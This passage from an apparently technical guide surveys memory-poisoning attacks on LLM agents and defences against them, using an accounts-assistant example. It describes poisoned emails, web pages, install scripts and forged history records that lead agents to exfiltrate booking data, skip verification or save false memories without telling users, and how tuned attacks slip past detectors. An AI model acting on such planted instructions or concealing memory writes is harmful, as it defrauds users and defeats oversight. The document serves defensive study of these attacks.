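Graphiti has the widest gap between storage and retrieval. It saves a record of each session, called an *episode*, and then extracts facts about relations, such as which supplier issued which invoice. The search that Yang and colleagues used returns up to ten of these facts and no episodes. If an instruction to transfer money is stored word for word in an episode but not extracted as a fact, the search can't return it. The researchers found this in a banking run they inspected by hand, but they don't report how many of the other missed retrievals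 have the same cause.

The text is still in the store, though, so it could start to reach the agent without any new attack if a developer later changed the search to return episodes as well. Memora's search, for example, finds relevant facts and then adds the episodes linked to them. In one example, none of the 12 facts it returned contained the poison, but one of the seven linked episodes did. A filter that checked only the facts would have missed it.

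### Attack texts tuned to the memory

To produce the tuned texts, Yang and colleagues gave a language model a description of each memory system and let it revise the attack over several rounds on separate practice tasks. They kept the version that affected the most later sessions while the agent still completed its legitimate work.

The tuning helped the attacks at different stages, depending on the memory system. On Mem0, more attacks survived fact extraction. On A-MEM, storage and retrieval hardly changed, but the agent acted on the poison in 47.13% of the sessions that retrieved it, up from 23.39%. On Letta, that figure rose from 23.59% to 64.06%.

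Some of the tuned texts had less effect than the plain ones in the session where the agent first read them. On Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in that session in 23.12% of runs with the plain text and 4.30% with the tuned one, even though the tuned text affected more trajectories afterwards. The pattern was the same on Mem0. Anyone who tested these texts only by watching what the agent did while reading them would have judged the more dangerous version safer.

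The texts also worked, though unevenly, on models the researchers had not tuned them for. With GPT-5.4 mini, they affected 84.95% of trajectories on Memora and 2.15% on Graphiti. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta included the poisoned memory in the model's context in every later session, and the model acted on it in 15.09% of those sessions.

### Competition from other memories

In the mixed trajectories, the poison had much less effect on tasks outside its own area. A-MEM retrieved it in 66.00% of those sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 5.37% of the cases where it was retrieved. A banking instruction has little bearing on a task like comparing car rentals. The effect also faded over time on four of the systems, but on Letta it stayed at about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions after the poisoning. This fits with Letta's core memory being in the context for every task.

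The researchers used the last 31 trajectories to test whether a memory that already holds many conversations is harder to poison. Before the tasks began, they loaded about 50 earlier sessions of harmless conversation, roughly 500 messages. They ran both these trajectories and the ones without a history with each of the four attack aims.

| Memory system | Trajectories affected: empty memory | Trajectories affected: about 50 earlier sessions | Later sessions affected: empty memory | Later sessions affected: about 50 earlier sessions |
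|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46.77% | 31.45% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 25.00% | 12.90% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 37.90% | 0.00% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 32.26% | 21.77% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 60.48% | 45.16% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

The attack stopped working on Letta. The poison still reached the store in 95.97% of runs, but later sessions retrieved it 7.94% of the time, down from 55.66%, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core and kept the poison from gaining a permanent place there. This is a guess, but another test supports it. When they planted the poison halfway through the single-area trajectories, the share of later sessions affected fell from 46.26% to 6.65% on Letta but rose slightly on Mem0, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

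If the guess is right, a memory that is always in the context is most at risk in the first days of use, when it holds little. For the accounts assistant, this would mean guarding a newly signed client's memory more closely than North's. Memora stays vulnerable even after long use, since the attack still affected nearly half its trajectories after 50 sessions. The poison didn't noticeably interfere with the agents' legitimate tasks, so a user has little reason to suspect anything.

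The comparison tests complete products with different search settings, so it can't show that graphs are safer than notes in general. A-MEM returns up to 5 notes, each of which can contain much of a session, while Mem0 returns up to 20 short facts. The same model ran the agents and judged the results, and it counted fragments of the attack as stored poison. Each trajectory contained one planted text, whereas a malicious supplier could plant text in a new invoice every month. The researchers left defences to future work, and Graphiti's low retrieval rate is a side effect of how it searches rather than a deliberate defence.

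### False memories about the user

Yang and colleagues' attacks are designed to trigger a fixed action in almost any later session. An attacker can also plant a false fact about the user and wait for a request where it matters. For example, a price list might cause the assistant to store a note that Ana prefers to skip order matching for invoices under £500. The note has no effect until Ana asks for a payment run, when the assistant appears to be helping her by following it.

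In *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this *sleeper memory poisoning*. They wrote one reusable attack template, using one language model to propose versions and another to criticise the failures, and combined it with 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. The false memories concerned preferences, beliefs or conversation in 500 pairs and actions the agent would take in the other 200.

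The researchers tested six models in two arrangements. In one, the model itself decides what to save, and in the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides. They then put poisoned memories into a pool of harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. Half the new requests were related to the planted memory. The table shows the results for memories about actions, with related requests in the last two columns.

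| Model | Stored, model decides | Stored, separate manager decides | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

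The paper's headline figure, the 60% to 89% range in the last column, covers only false memories that were both stored and retrieved by the paper's definition, although the abstract of *Hidden in Memory* in the ICML listing gives it as a share of successful injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false memories retrieved for it, but it had stored so few that multiplying its storage, retrieval and action rates gives a success rate of about 4% ($0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.037$). Pulipaka and colleagues report that, across all three stages, related requests led to the attacker's intended action in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model. For memories about preferences and conversation, the range was 41.0% to 73.9%.

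The attack succeeded in at most 5.0% of cases when requests were unrelated. Yang and colleagues also saw a drop outside the poison's own area. The two papers differ more on how often an agent acts on poison it has retrieved, probably in large part because they chose tasks differently. Pulipaka and colleagues picked later requests to suit the memory, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many that offer no natural occasion for the attack.

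The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the assistants' public websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that the method works on real products, but they don't measure its overall success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

Warnings in the system prompt protected some models better than others. One set of warnings, refined by automatic search, cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted the template to the warnings. On Claude and Gemini, the same warnings cut the rate to zero, and it stayed there.

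### A single email

A different attack did far better against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looks well protected in those results. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write one email that makes an agent save a false memory without mentioning it to the user, a method they call MemGhost. The attacker cannot query the victim's agent or see how it reacts, so the training uses a local imitation of such an agent.

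An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, its reply did not reveal the attack, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. On 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software kit with Sonnet 4.6. Seven simpler attacks never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, so a model's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist another.

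These rates are for background work, where the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and nobody is watching. When the user asked for the emails in a chat, the attack's success rate fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. When the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, the rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. This request mostly exposed the attack without preventing it, since OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Somebody has to read the reply and delete the entry.

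Zhang and colleagues targeted the files that an agent loads in every session. During training, an entry in such a file received five times the credit of an entry that the agent would have to search for later. The attack doesn't depend on these files, since 85.7% of the background attacks still succeeded when the researchers replaced the files with Mem0.

The test cases favour the attacker in one respect, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidates whose false memory changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when placed directly in the store. They trained on 52 of those and tested on the other 56. The results therefore measure how well the email delivers memories already known to work, and a randomly chosen false memory would do worse.

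### Evidence from products

Three security teams have published evidence about memory poisoning in commercial assistants. Unit 42 and Cisco attacked their own set-ups, while Microsoft counted attempts by companies. None of the teams documented a customer losing money or data through a poisoned memory.

In a demonstration published in October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. The victim asks the assistant to read a web page that contains hidden text. The reply looks normal because the hidden text targets the summariser. When the victim books a trip days later, the assistant quietly sends the booking details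 to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contains them.

Each user had a separate memory, which limited the damage to one victim but did not prevent the attack. Operators can keep such summaries, including poisoned ones, for up to 365 days. The default template also gives the summariser its earlier summaries, so a malicious instruction could plausibly pass from one summary to the next, though the demonstration did not show this.

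Unit 42 doesn't regard the problem as a flaw in Bedrock, and it reports no patch. Amazon replied that its Guardrails feature protects against this effectively when the policy against prompt attacks is enabled, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can mitigate the specific attack. Unit 42 ran its demonstration with these optional protections off, so it didn't measure how often they would work.

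Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code begins with an ordinary software installation. A user asks the agent to set up a project, the agent offers to install the required packages, and the user approves. One package contains a script that runs during installation with the user's permissions and overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such a file into its system prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key, it recommended a source file shared with everyone on the project and gave no warning.

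The script wrote to the files directly, so the agent never chose to save anything. The attacker is therefore more like the thief with the database password than the supplier with an invoice. The script also made the attack persist outside memory. It changed a global setting that inserts text before every prompt, and it added a line to the user's command-line configuration that switches automatic memory back on whenever Claude Code starts. Deleting the false memories would have left both changes in place.

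In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. This reduces their authority, but a script running as the user can still edit the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts a machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Cisco researcher Idan Habler told Help Net Security that a single poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task). Cisco's own account shows it reaching one user's other projects and sessions. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article for the nonprofit software security foundation OWASP, a Cisco researcher uses the case to illustrate the memory poisoning entry in OWASP's agent security list.

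The only evidence of attempts outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026). In February, its security researchers reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies designed to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. The prompts were in links to assistants that the researchers had seen in email traffic over 60 days. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to write a summary and then remember the company as a trusted source. All the senders were genuine businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools for making such buttons are available as a way to promote websites.

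The figure of 50 counts prompts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the recommendation. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it presents its stories of ruined investors and misled parents as hypothetical. It has added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours people had reported. The true number of attempts is probably higher, though, because a search of email traffic misses buttons that people click while browsing.

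These links also get past a simple check on where a memory came from, because if Ana clicks such a button on a supplier's website, the assistant receives the supplier's sentence as a message from Ana.

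## Recording where each memory came from and how far to trust it

When a supplier emails to say its bank account has changed, software can record that the claim came from outside North and that nobody there has checked it, even though the wording doesn't show whether the claim is genuine. *Provenance* is the record of where a stored entry came from and which earlier entries were used to create it.

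A *trust tier* is a label, set by software rather than the model, that limits what an agent may do with an entry. A trust score estimates how reliable the entry is. Suppose Acorn, a stationery supplier, sends North one email about its opening hours and another about its bank account. Both get the same tier because they come from the same kind of source, but a model might give the opening hours a higher score.

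Scores help an agent choose among entries. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores ratings such as reward and confidence with each entry and uses them to decide what to retrieve, merge or archive. The system beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but the benchmarks were ordinary coding and web tasks. An attacker can write text that earns a high score, as happened in the retest by Sunil and colleagues.

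Ordinary code compares a tier with a rule before a tool runs, so the check doesn't depend on whether an email persuades the model. Telling the model in the system prompt to be careful with suppliers' emails is weaker protection, because the model weighs that instruction against everything else in its context window, and a well-written email can override that instruction. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the code that performs the check reads the labels on the retrieved entries directly and ignores the model's own account of which entries it used.

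### A memory record and its permissions

A record in the accounts assistant's memory could have nine fields. The example is an entry the assistant saved after reading Acorn's email about its bank account.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The stored text | Acorn's new account number ends in 4417 |
| Kind | Fact, experience or procedure | Fact |
| Source | The channel that delivered the information | Email from outside North |
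| Author | The person or program that wrote the original words | Acorn's billing address, identity unchecked |
| Session | The session that saved the entry | Ana's payment run, 3 November |
| Tier | The limit on how the agent may use it | Outside |
| Parents | The entries and documents that went into it | Acorn's email of 2 November |
| Expiry | The date when the software stops retrieving it | 3 December |
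| Confirmation | Who approved which exact text, and for what use | None |

The model can write the content and suggest the kind. Software has to fill in the other fields, because a model that has just read a hostile email might report that Ana wrote it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a more detailed record that links each entry to the user's original request, the planning step, the tool call that produced the content and the permission that allowed the write. The record also includes settings that let an operator quarantine an entry or keep it out of later sessions.

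Each memory needs separate fields for source and author because they can differ, as when the "Summarize with AI" buttons send a supplier's sentence in Ana's name. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting persistent memory, has a trusted label for text that the user typed. The assistant could also distinguish typed text from text filled in by a link if the software recorded which messages a link had filled in.

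Three tiers are enough for the example:

| Tier | Typical origin | Inform an answer | Fill a tool argument | Authorise an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Supplier emails, web pages | Yes, with the source shown | Only where a false value does little harm | No |
| Checked | North's register of suppliers | Yes | Yes, for the arguments that a rule lists | No |
| User | Text that Ana typed | Yes | Yes | Yes, within Ana's own powers |

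If Ana asks whether Acorn has been in touch, the assistant may use the outside entry to tell her about the new account. It may not put that account number into a payment form, because the tier forbids using the entry to fill a tool argument. Authorising an action means supplying the reason to go ahead with it. North's register can supply a correct account number but can't authorise a payment, because an account number isn't evidence that North owes Acorn any money.

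Ouyang and Hou write such rules for individual arguments. In their example of a bank transfer, the recipient can come from a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user. A to-do note from an outside source may appear in the same prompt, but the software won't accept a recipient from it.

### The lowest trust among the inputs

Agents constantly write new entries from old ones, so the software needs a rule for labelling the results. Kenneth Biba described one in his 1977 work on integrity in computer systems: a program that reads less trusted data drops to the level of that data. Applied to memory, the rule gives a derived entry the lowest tier among its inputs. If outside is 1, checked is 2 and user is 3, then for an entry $c$ with parents $P(c)$,

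$$\text{tier}(c) = \min_{p \in P(c)} \text{tier}(p).$$

Suppose a conversation contains a tier 3 message from Ana, "Pay Acorn on the 25th", and a tier 1 email from Acorn about the account ending in 4417. Compaction combines them into "Pay Acorn on the 25th, to the account ending in 4417". This summary reads like an instruction from Ana, but its tier is $\min(3, 1) = 1$, so it is an outside entry. The assistant can still mention the summary to Ana, but can't use it to fill in the account number or to justify the payment.

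The rule also lowers trust in the date, even though Ana gave it. Asking the model for two separate sentences doesn't solve this, because the email was in the context window while the model wrote both and could have influenced either. The software can instead compact Ana's messages and the supplier's separately, or keep Ana's original message alongside the summary. On the 25th, the payment tool then takes the date from Ana's entry and the account number from North's register.

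### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the combination rule within a single run. *Information-flow control* means attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves through a program. In the simplest version, the software keeps one label for the whole conversation. Once the agent reads one outside email, the conversation counts as untrusted, and the software blocks any tool call with serious consequences.

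Their system, FIDES, avoids much of this by hiding the email from the model that plans the work. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise Acorn's latest email and send the summary to her manager:

1. The planning model requests the email. The software stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable. The summary goes into another variable.
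3. The planning model tells the messaging tool to send the second variable to Ana's manager. The software inserts the text just before the tool runs.

The planning model never reads the email, so nothing in the email can change the recipient. The email can still cause the second model to write an empty or false summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter rule could require trusted arguments too, though that would stop the assistant from sending this summary.

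CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, makes a similar division. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table's last four columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

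| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack on both systems. Hiding text mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules. With the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged over the four areas, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Even so, FIDES with the rules completed only 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without them.

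The rules caused many of the banking failures by design. They forbid a payment after the agent has read untrusted text, but some tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An accounts assistant has the same problem, since it must read each invoice before paying it.

The zeros in the table depend on two choices by the researchers. They marked every field that AgentDojo uses for an attack as untrusted, whereas an operator has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where attacks will come from. They also excluded successful attacks that they considered harmless or wrongly scored, including those that changed the wording of a text but not the agent's plan. Altered wording can do harm later if an agent with long-term memory saves it as a fact.

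### Dates, lists and free text

Sometimes the planning model needs information from untrusted text before it can continue. For example, Ana might ask the assistant to schedule a call if Acorn has requested one, so the next step depends on the email. FIDES can have the second model answer only yes or no, and the software enforces that format. The planning model then receives one bit, which can't contain an instruction to email the payroll file to a stranger.

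A choice from eight options carries three bits, and a date within the next year carries fewer than nine. Free text has no such limit, so it can contain a full set of instructions. FIDES therefore adds the data type to the label. A rule can then let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not on free text from the same email. The benchmark results don't measure how well this works, because Costa and colleagues left the fixed formats out of the version they tested.

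A restricted format limits what an attacker can express, but a single wrong value can still do harm. A British sort code and account number total 14 digits, which is too short for an instruction, but false ones could send North's money to a thief. It would be safer to use the email only to choose among accounts that North has already verified. The worst result would then be a payment to the wrong known supplier.

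### Labels that survive storage and retrieval

FIDES keeps its labels with the messages and variables of a running agent. If the agent saves a summary as plain text, a later session gets the text without the label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that a model can also lose labels when it paraphrases or combines its inputs.

The system therefore has to store the tier and the parent list in the same record as the content, and recalculate the tier whenever the content is rewritten. It also has to return the label with the text on retrieval and apply the combination rule to whatever a new session loads. The record needs protection, such as signatures, against anyone who edits the label in the database.

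Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a system that checked signatures but kept no parent links, using a test with two sessions. In the first session, an agent summarised a document from an outside vendor and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed to send an email. The system without parent links allowed the email because the summary carried a genuine signature and looked like the user's own. MemLineage followed the link back to the vendor's document and blocked the email.

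They repeated this workflow with live models. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, so its trials could not show whether the defence works.

*PerMIT* extends FIDES's text-hiding approach to persistent memory. When the planning model's memory search returns an untrusted entry, the model receives a reference instead of the text. An instruction that an attacker planted in one session therefore can't change the plan in a later one. The text can reach a tool only after the software has shown it to the user word for word and the user has accepted it for that tool.

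### When everything becomes untrusted

Under the combination rule, trust never rises by itself. *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that after $n$ actions, a run that started at trust level $t_0$ and received inputs at levels $r_1, \dots, r_n$ has the level

$$t = \min\{t_0, r_1, \dots, r_n\}.$$

A single outside email lowers the trust level for the rest of the run. Later sessions that load memories from that run also start at a low level, and after a few months most of the assistant's memory could be unusable for payments. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, gives this as the reason for labelling each memory entry separately rather than each session as a whole.

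Labeling entries separately helps only if the rules that use those labels are equally specific. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers and emails, in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule applied to the whole context blocked all 13. Rules applied to individual arguments allowed 9 and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied. In some cases, the software replaced the attacker's recipient with the one on a trusted bill, and it refused the action when it had no trusted value. The checks were scripted and used no live model, so they tested the rules but not how an agent would respond to a refusal.

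The software can also try to ignore parents that had little influence on an entry. MemLineage has an option in which a second model gives each parent $p$ of an entry $c$ a weight $w(p, c)$ between 0 and 1, and only parents above a threshold $\tau$ affect the new label. The system numbers its levels in the opposite direction, with 0 for trusted and 3 for external, so it takes the maximum:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P(c),\; w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p).$$

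This keeps a brief look at a web page from making a whole report untrusted, but a long chain of summaries can lose the label. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting. With $\tau = 0.3$, the label survived three steps ($0.9 \times 0.7^2 = 0.441$) but not five ($0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.216$), so the fifth entry counted as trusted. An attacker who expects repeated compaction could exploit this. A payment assistant is safer if it counts everything in the context window as a parent and recovers usefulness through separate compactions and rules for individual arguments.

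### True facts and careless confirmations

A tier describes an entry's origin, so a true statement from an untrusted page still gets the lowest tier. If Acorn has changed banks, its email is correct, but the assistant is still right to refuse to pay based on it. Once a clerk has independently confirmed the number and entered it in North's register, the assistant can create a new checked-tier entry from the register.

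*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that proof of origin could justify looser rules, for instance when documentation carries its publisher's signature. This works well for software documentation but less well for bank details, because a thief who has broken into Acorn's mailbox can send an email that passes every check on the sender.

Users can also raise an entry's trust by confirming it. In *PerMIT*, the software shows the user the exact stored text and, if the user accepts it, copies it into a new entry labelled "confirmed". The confirmation is valid for one tool, and the original entry remains untrusted. If Ana confirms the number ending in 4417 for payments, she hasn't approved anything else in Acorn's email.

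None of this helps if Ana clicks "accept" without reading. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire users out and make them easier to deceive. The assistant should therefore ask rarely and, when it does ask, show the old account number beside the new one. For bank details, it could require Ana to note how she checked them, such as by calling a phone number North already had on file. The confirmation field also records who approved the number, which makes a mistake easier to trace.

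### Letting a model score each entry

Some defences try to recognise false entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) first shows how easily an attacker can plant them. Its attack, GhostWriter, uses emails and calendar invitations containing false claims, such as a colleague's change of address. Across five memory systems and four models, agents without a defence saved about 98% of the claims. When an agent retrieved a claim in a later session, the claim changed its behaviour about 60% of the time.

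Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a model score each candidate entry before the agent saves it. There are three versions of increasing strictness. The middle version asks the model for four numbers between 0 and 1: future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and origin $o$. A formula then combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o).$$

The agent saves the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. The scoring guide sets the type score at 1.0 for instructions, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for facts. An untrusted email gets an origin score of 0.2.

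This formula can miss a false bank account, which is where the accounts assistant most needs protection. If the model classifies the account as a contact detail, then $V = 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, far below the limit. Even with the lowest reliability score, an entry that looks essential gets $U = 0.6$ and passes. Under the guide, no fact or contact detail can reach the limit for $V$, whatever its source. In the tests, this version still let through 70% to 84% of the planted claims on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

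The strictest version uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any entry that seems able to cause harm. A second model looks for signs that the email manipulated the first one. The average share of planted claims that agents saved fell to 15% across GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was still 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues also added a screen that rechecks memories at retrieval. With both parts, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% of the time on Llama.

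The agents became only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues asked them questions about a simulated working week and gave them tasks such as sending emails. On the A-Mem memory system, the strictest version or the retrieval screen lowered the similarity between the agents' answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every model except DeepSeek, whose scores stayed about the same. Accuracy in using tools changed little.

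But the test covered only five simulated days, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. They also used a model to judge an entry's origin, which software could read from the mail server. AM-Sentry would make a reasonable extra filter in front of a tiered store, but a high score shouldn't let an email authorise a payment.

### Comparing entries and forging a history

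According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard has the agent reason separately from each retrieved memory and compares the results. It drops memories that lead to reasoning different from the majority's and saves the failures as lessons for later. If four past records show the assistant matching invoices with orders and a fifth shows it skipping that step, A-MemGuard would drop the fifth.

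The comparison requires several similar records. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version and had to skip the check when there was only one record. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit stored facts, since a fact has no line of reasoning to compare. Both limits can apply to a new supplier's account number, which is a fact and is usually stored in a single record.

An attacker can also create a false majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) introduces an attack called FARMA that forges records of the agent's own past work. The attacker needs write access to the memory store. One target was an agent that checks patient data before importing it into a hospital database. The attacker added three entries stating that earlier systems had already completed the checks, then ten more rounds of entries that cited the growing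 number of earlier runs as an established practice.

The agent reads in the forged entries that the checks are complete, so it imports the data directly, even though the entries contain no instruction to skip the checks. In the accounts assistant's memory, a similar entry could falsely record that the assistant had already verified Acorn's new account. The researchers ran 50 trials per setting and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and unsafely with the forged one.

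| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, on each of three models | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to what other information each one had. The hospital agent had to choose whether to run the checks, and it had no information that contradicted the forged record. The other agents also saw search results or product listings. An agent approving a payment is in a position more like the hospital agent's.

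SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, has five layers, one of which checks provenance. A provenance check gives no protection if whoever writes an entry can also choose its label. In this attack, the attacker had labelled each entry as verified and as the agent's own work. The layer accepted those labels, so removing it made no difference to the results.

Even a genuine record from the agent shouldn't automatically get a high tier. If the assistant wrote "account verified" after reading only Acorn's email, the combination rule gives that entry the outside tier. This prevents a supplier from gaining a higher tier by persuading the assistant to write a false history, but it can't stop a thief from editing the tier directly.

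The layer that worked checks for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases, claims of perfect success and references to more past runs than the store contains. It raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records. But the researchers took its list of suspicious phrases from their own attack's templates. When an attacker who knew the patterns reworded the entries, the layer gave no significant protection.

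*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) checks a claim about past work against a log of what the agent did, rather than judging the claim's wording. The log is tamper-evident, and the attacker can't write to it. The paper reports that this reduced successful attacks to zero on three models, including attacks aimed at the defence itself. Such a log could prove that the accounts assistant had looked up Acorn in the register on 3 November, but not that the register was correct.

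### Removing an entry and its descendants

Parent links also help with cleanup. An administrator might find the false note about copying North's payment lists only after the assistant has built a monthly procedure from its December record, and deleting the note may leave that procedure in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an attack called SkillJack, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through learned skills continued after someone deleted the original poisoned records.

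*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) follows the links forward. If $F$ is the set of entries known to be bad, the entries to withdraw are

$$C(F) = \text{everything reachable from } F \text{ along influence links, including } F.$$

The software first blocks retrieval of every entry in $C(F)$, so that no session can use a descendant during the repair. It then rebuilds the descendants from their remaining valid inputs and returns them to use once they pass a check. It would restore the monthly procedure without the copying step. A link that shows only that two entries cover similar subjects doesn't make one a descendant of the other, because similarity doesn't mean that one influenced the other.

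*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) marks an entry as affected only if a recorded dependency connects it to the fault, so being written later isn't enough either. If Ana typed a new payment date an hour after the poisoning, her entry stays.

Selective repair is difficult. In *MemSecBench* (2026), agents passed the test for removing the poison in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, but passed the test for preserving harmless memories in only 62.5%. Wiping the whole store would also remove the poison, but North would lose years of useful records.

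*memorywire* (2026) uses a recovery score that takes both risks into account. It combines the share of poison removed ($ER$), the share of useful memory kept ($UR$) and resistance to the poison coming back ($RR$):

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR.$$

Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero on the benchmark. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, while provenance was the most effective tool for recovery in the tests. The developers of *memorywire* also built the benchmark, but the detectors' low score is consistent with their failure to recognise plausible falsehoods elsewhere.

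If links are missing, the software can't find every entry derived from a given one. By default, MemLineage trusts a derived entry with no recorded parents, and Ouyang and Hou show that an attack succeeds when the agent leaves out the untrusted parent. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents. But it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly, so the user would have to confirm such instructions again.

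If the links are incomplete, an administrator can use the session field to withdraw every entry written in the affected sessions, including the good ones. Some effects can't be traced through links in the store at all. If Ana read the false account number in one of the assistant's answers and later typed it into a new instruction, the software would record her as the author and give the number the highest tier.

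## Encrypting checkpoints and detecting changes to them

Trust tiers and parent links don't stop someone who has stolen the database password. That person can edit the tiers and links, change a checkpoint so that Ana's approval appears complete, or copy the tables and read them. The operator needs encryption with keys stored outside the database and a way to detect changes.

### What each kind of encryption stops

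*Disk encryption* scrambles everything on a storage device and unscrambles it for the running server. It protects the data if someone steals the drive, but not if someone logs in to the database with a stolen password, because the server decrypts the data for every login it accepts. Encrypted cloud storage has the same weakness. LangChain's *How do I enable KMS encryption for S3 storage in self-hosted LangSmith?* explains how to encrypt the files that LangSmith, LangChain's platform for running and monitoring agents, keeps in Amazon's S3 storage service. The encryption key is kept in a *key management service* (KMS), a separate system that holds keys and controls who may use them. LangSmith's own account has permission to use the key, so an attacker who takes over that account can read the files.

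With *application encryption*, the agent's software encrypts each record before sending it to the database. A thief with the database password or a contractor who copies a backup then finds unreadable bytes. But the software needs the key while it runs, so the encryption doesn't stop anyone who controls the running agent.

Hiding a record doesn't necessarily reveal changes to it. Some modes of encryption combine each byte of the text, $p$, with a secret byte, $k$, using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that flips the bits of $p$ wherever $k$ has a 1. Doing it again restores the text:

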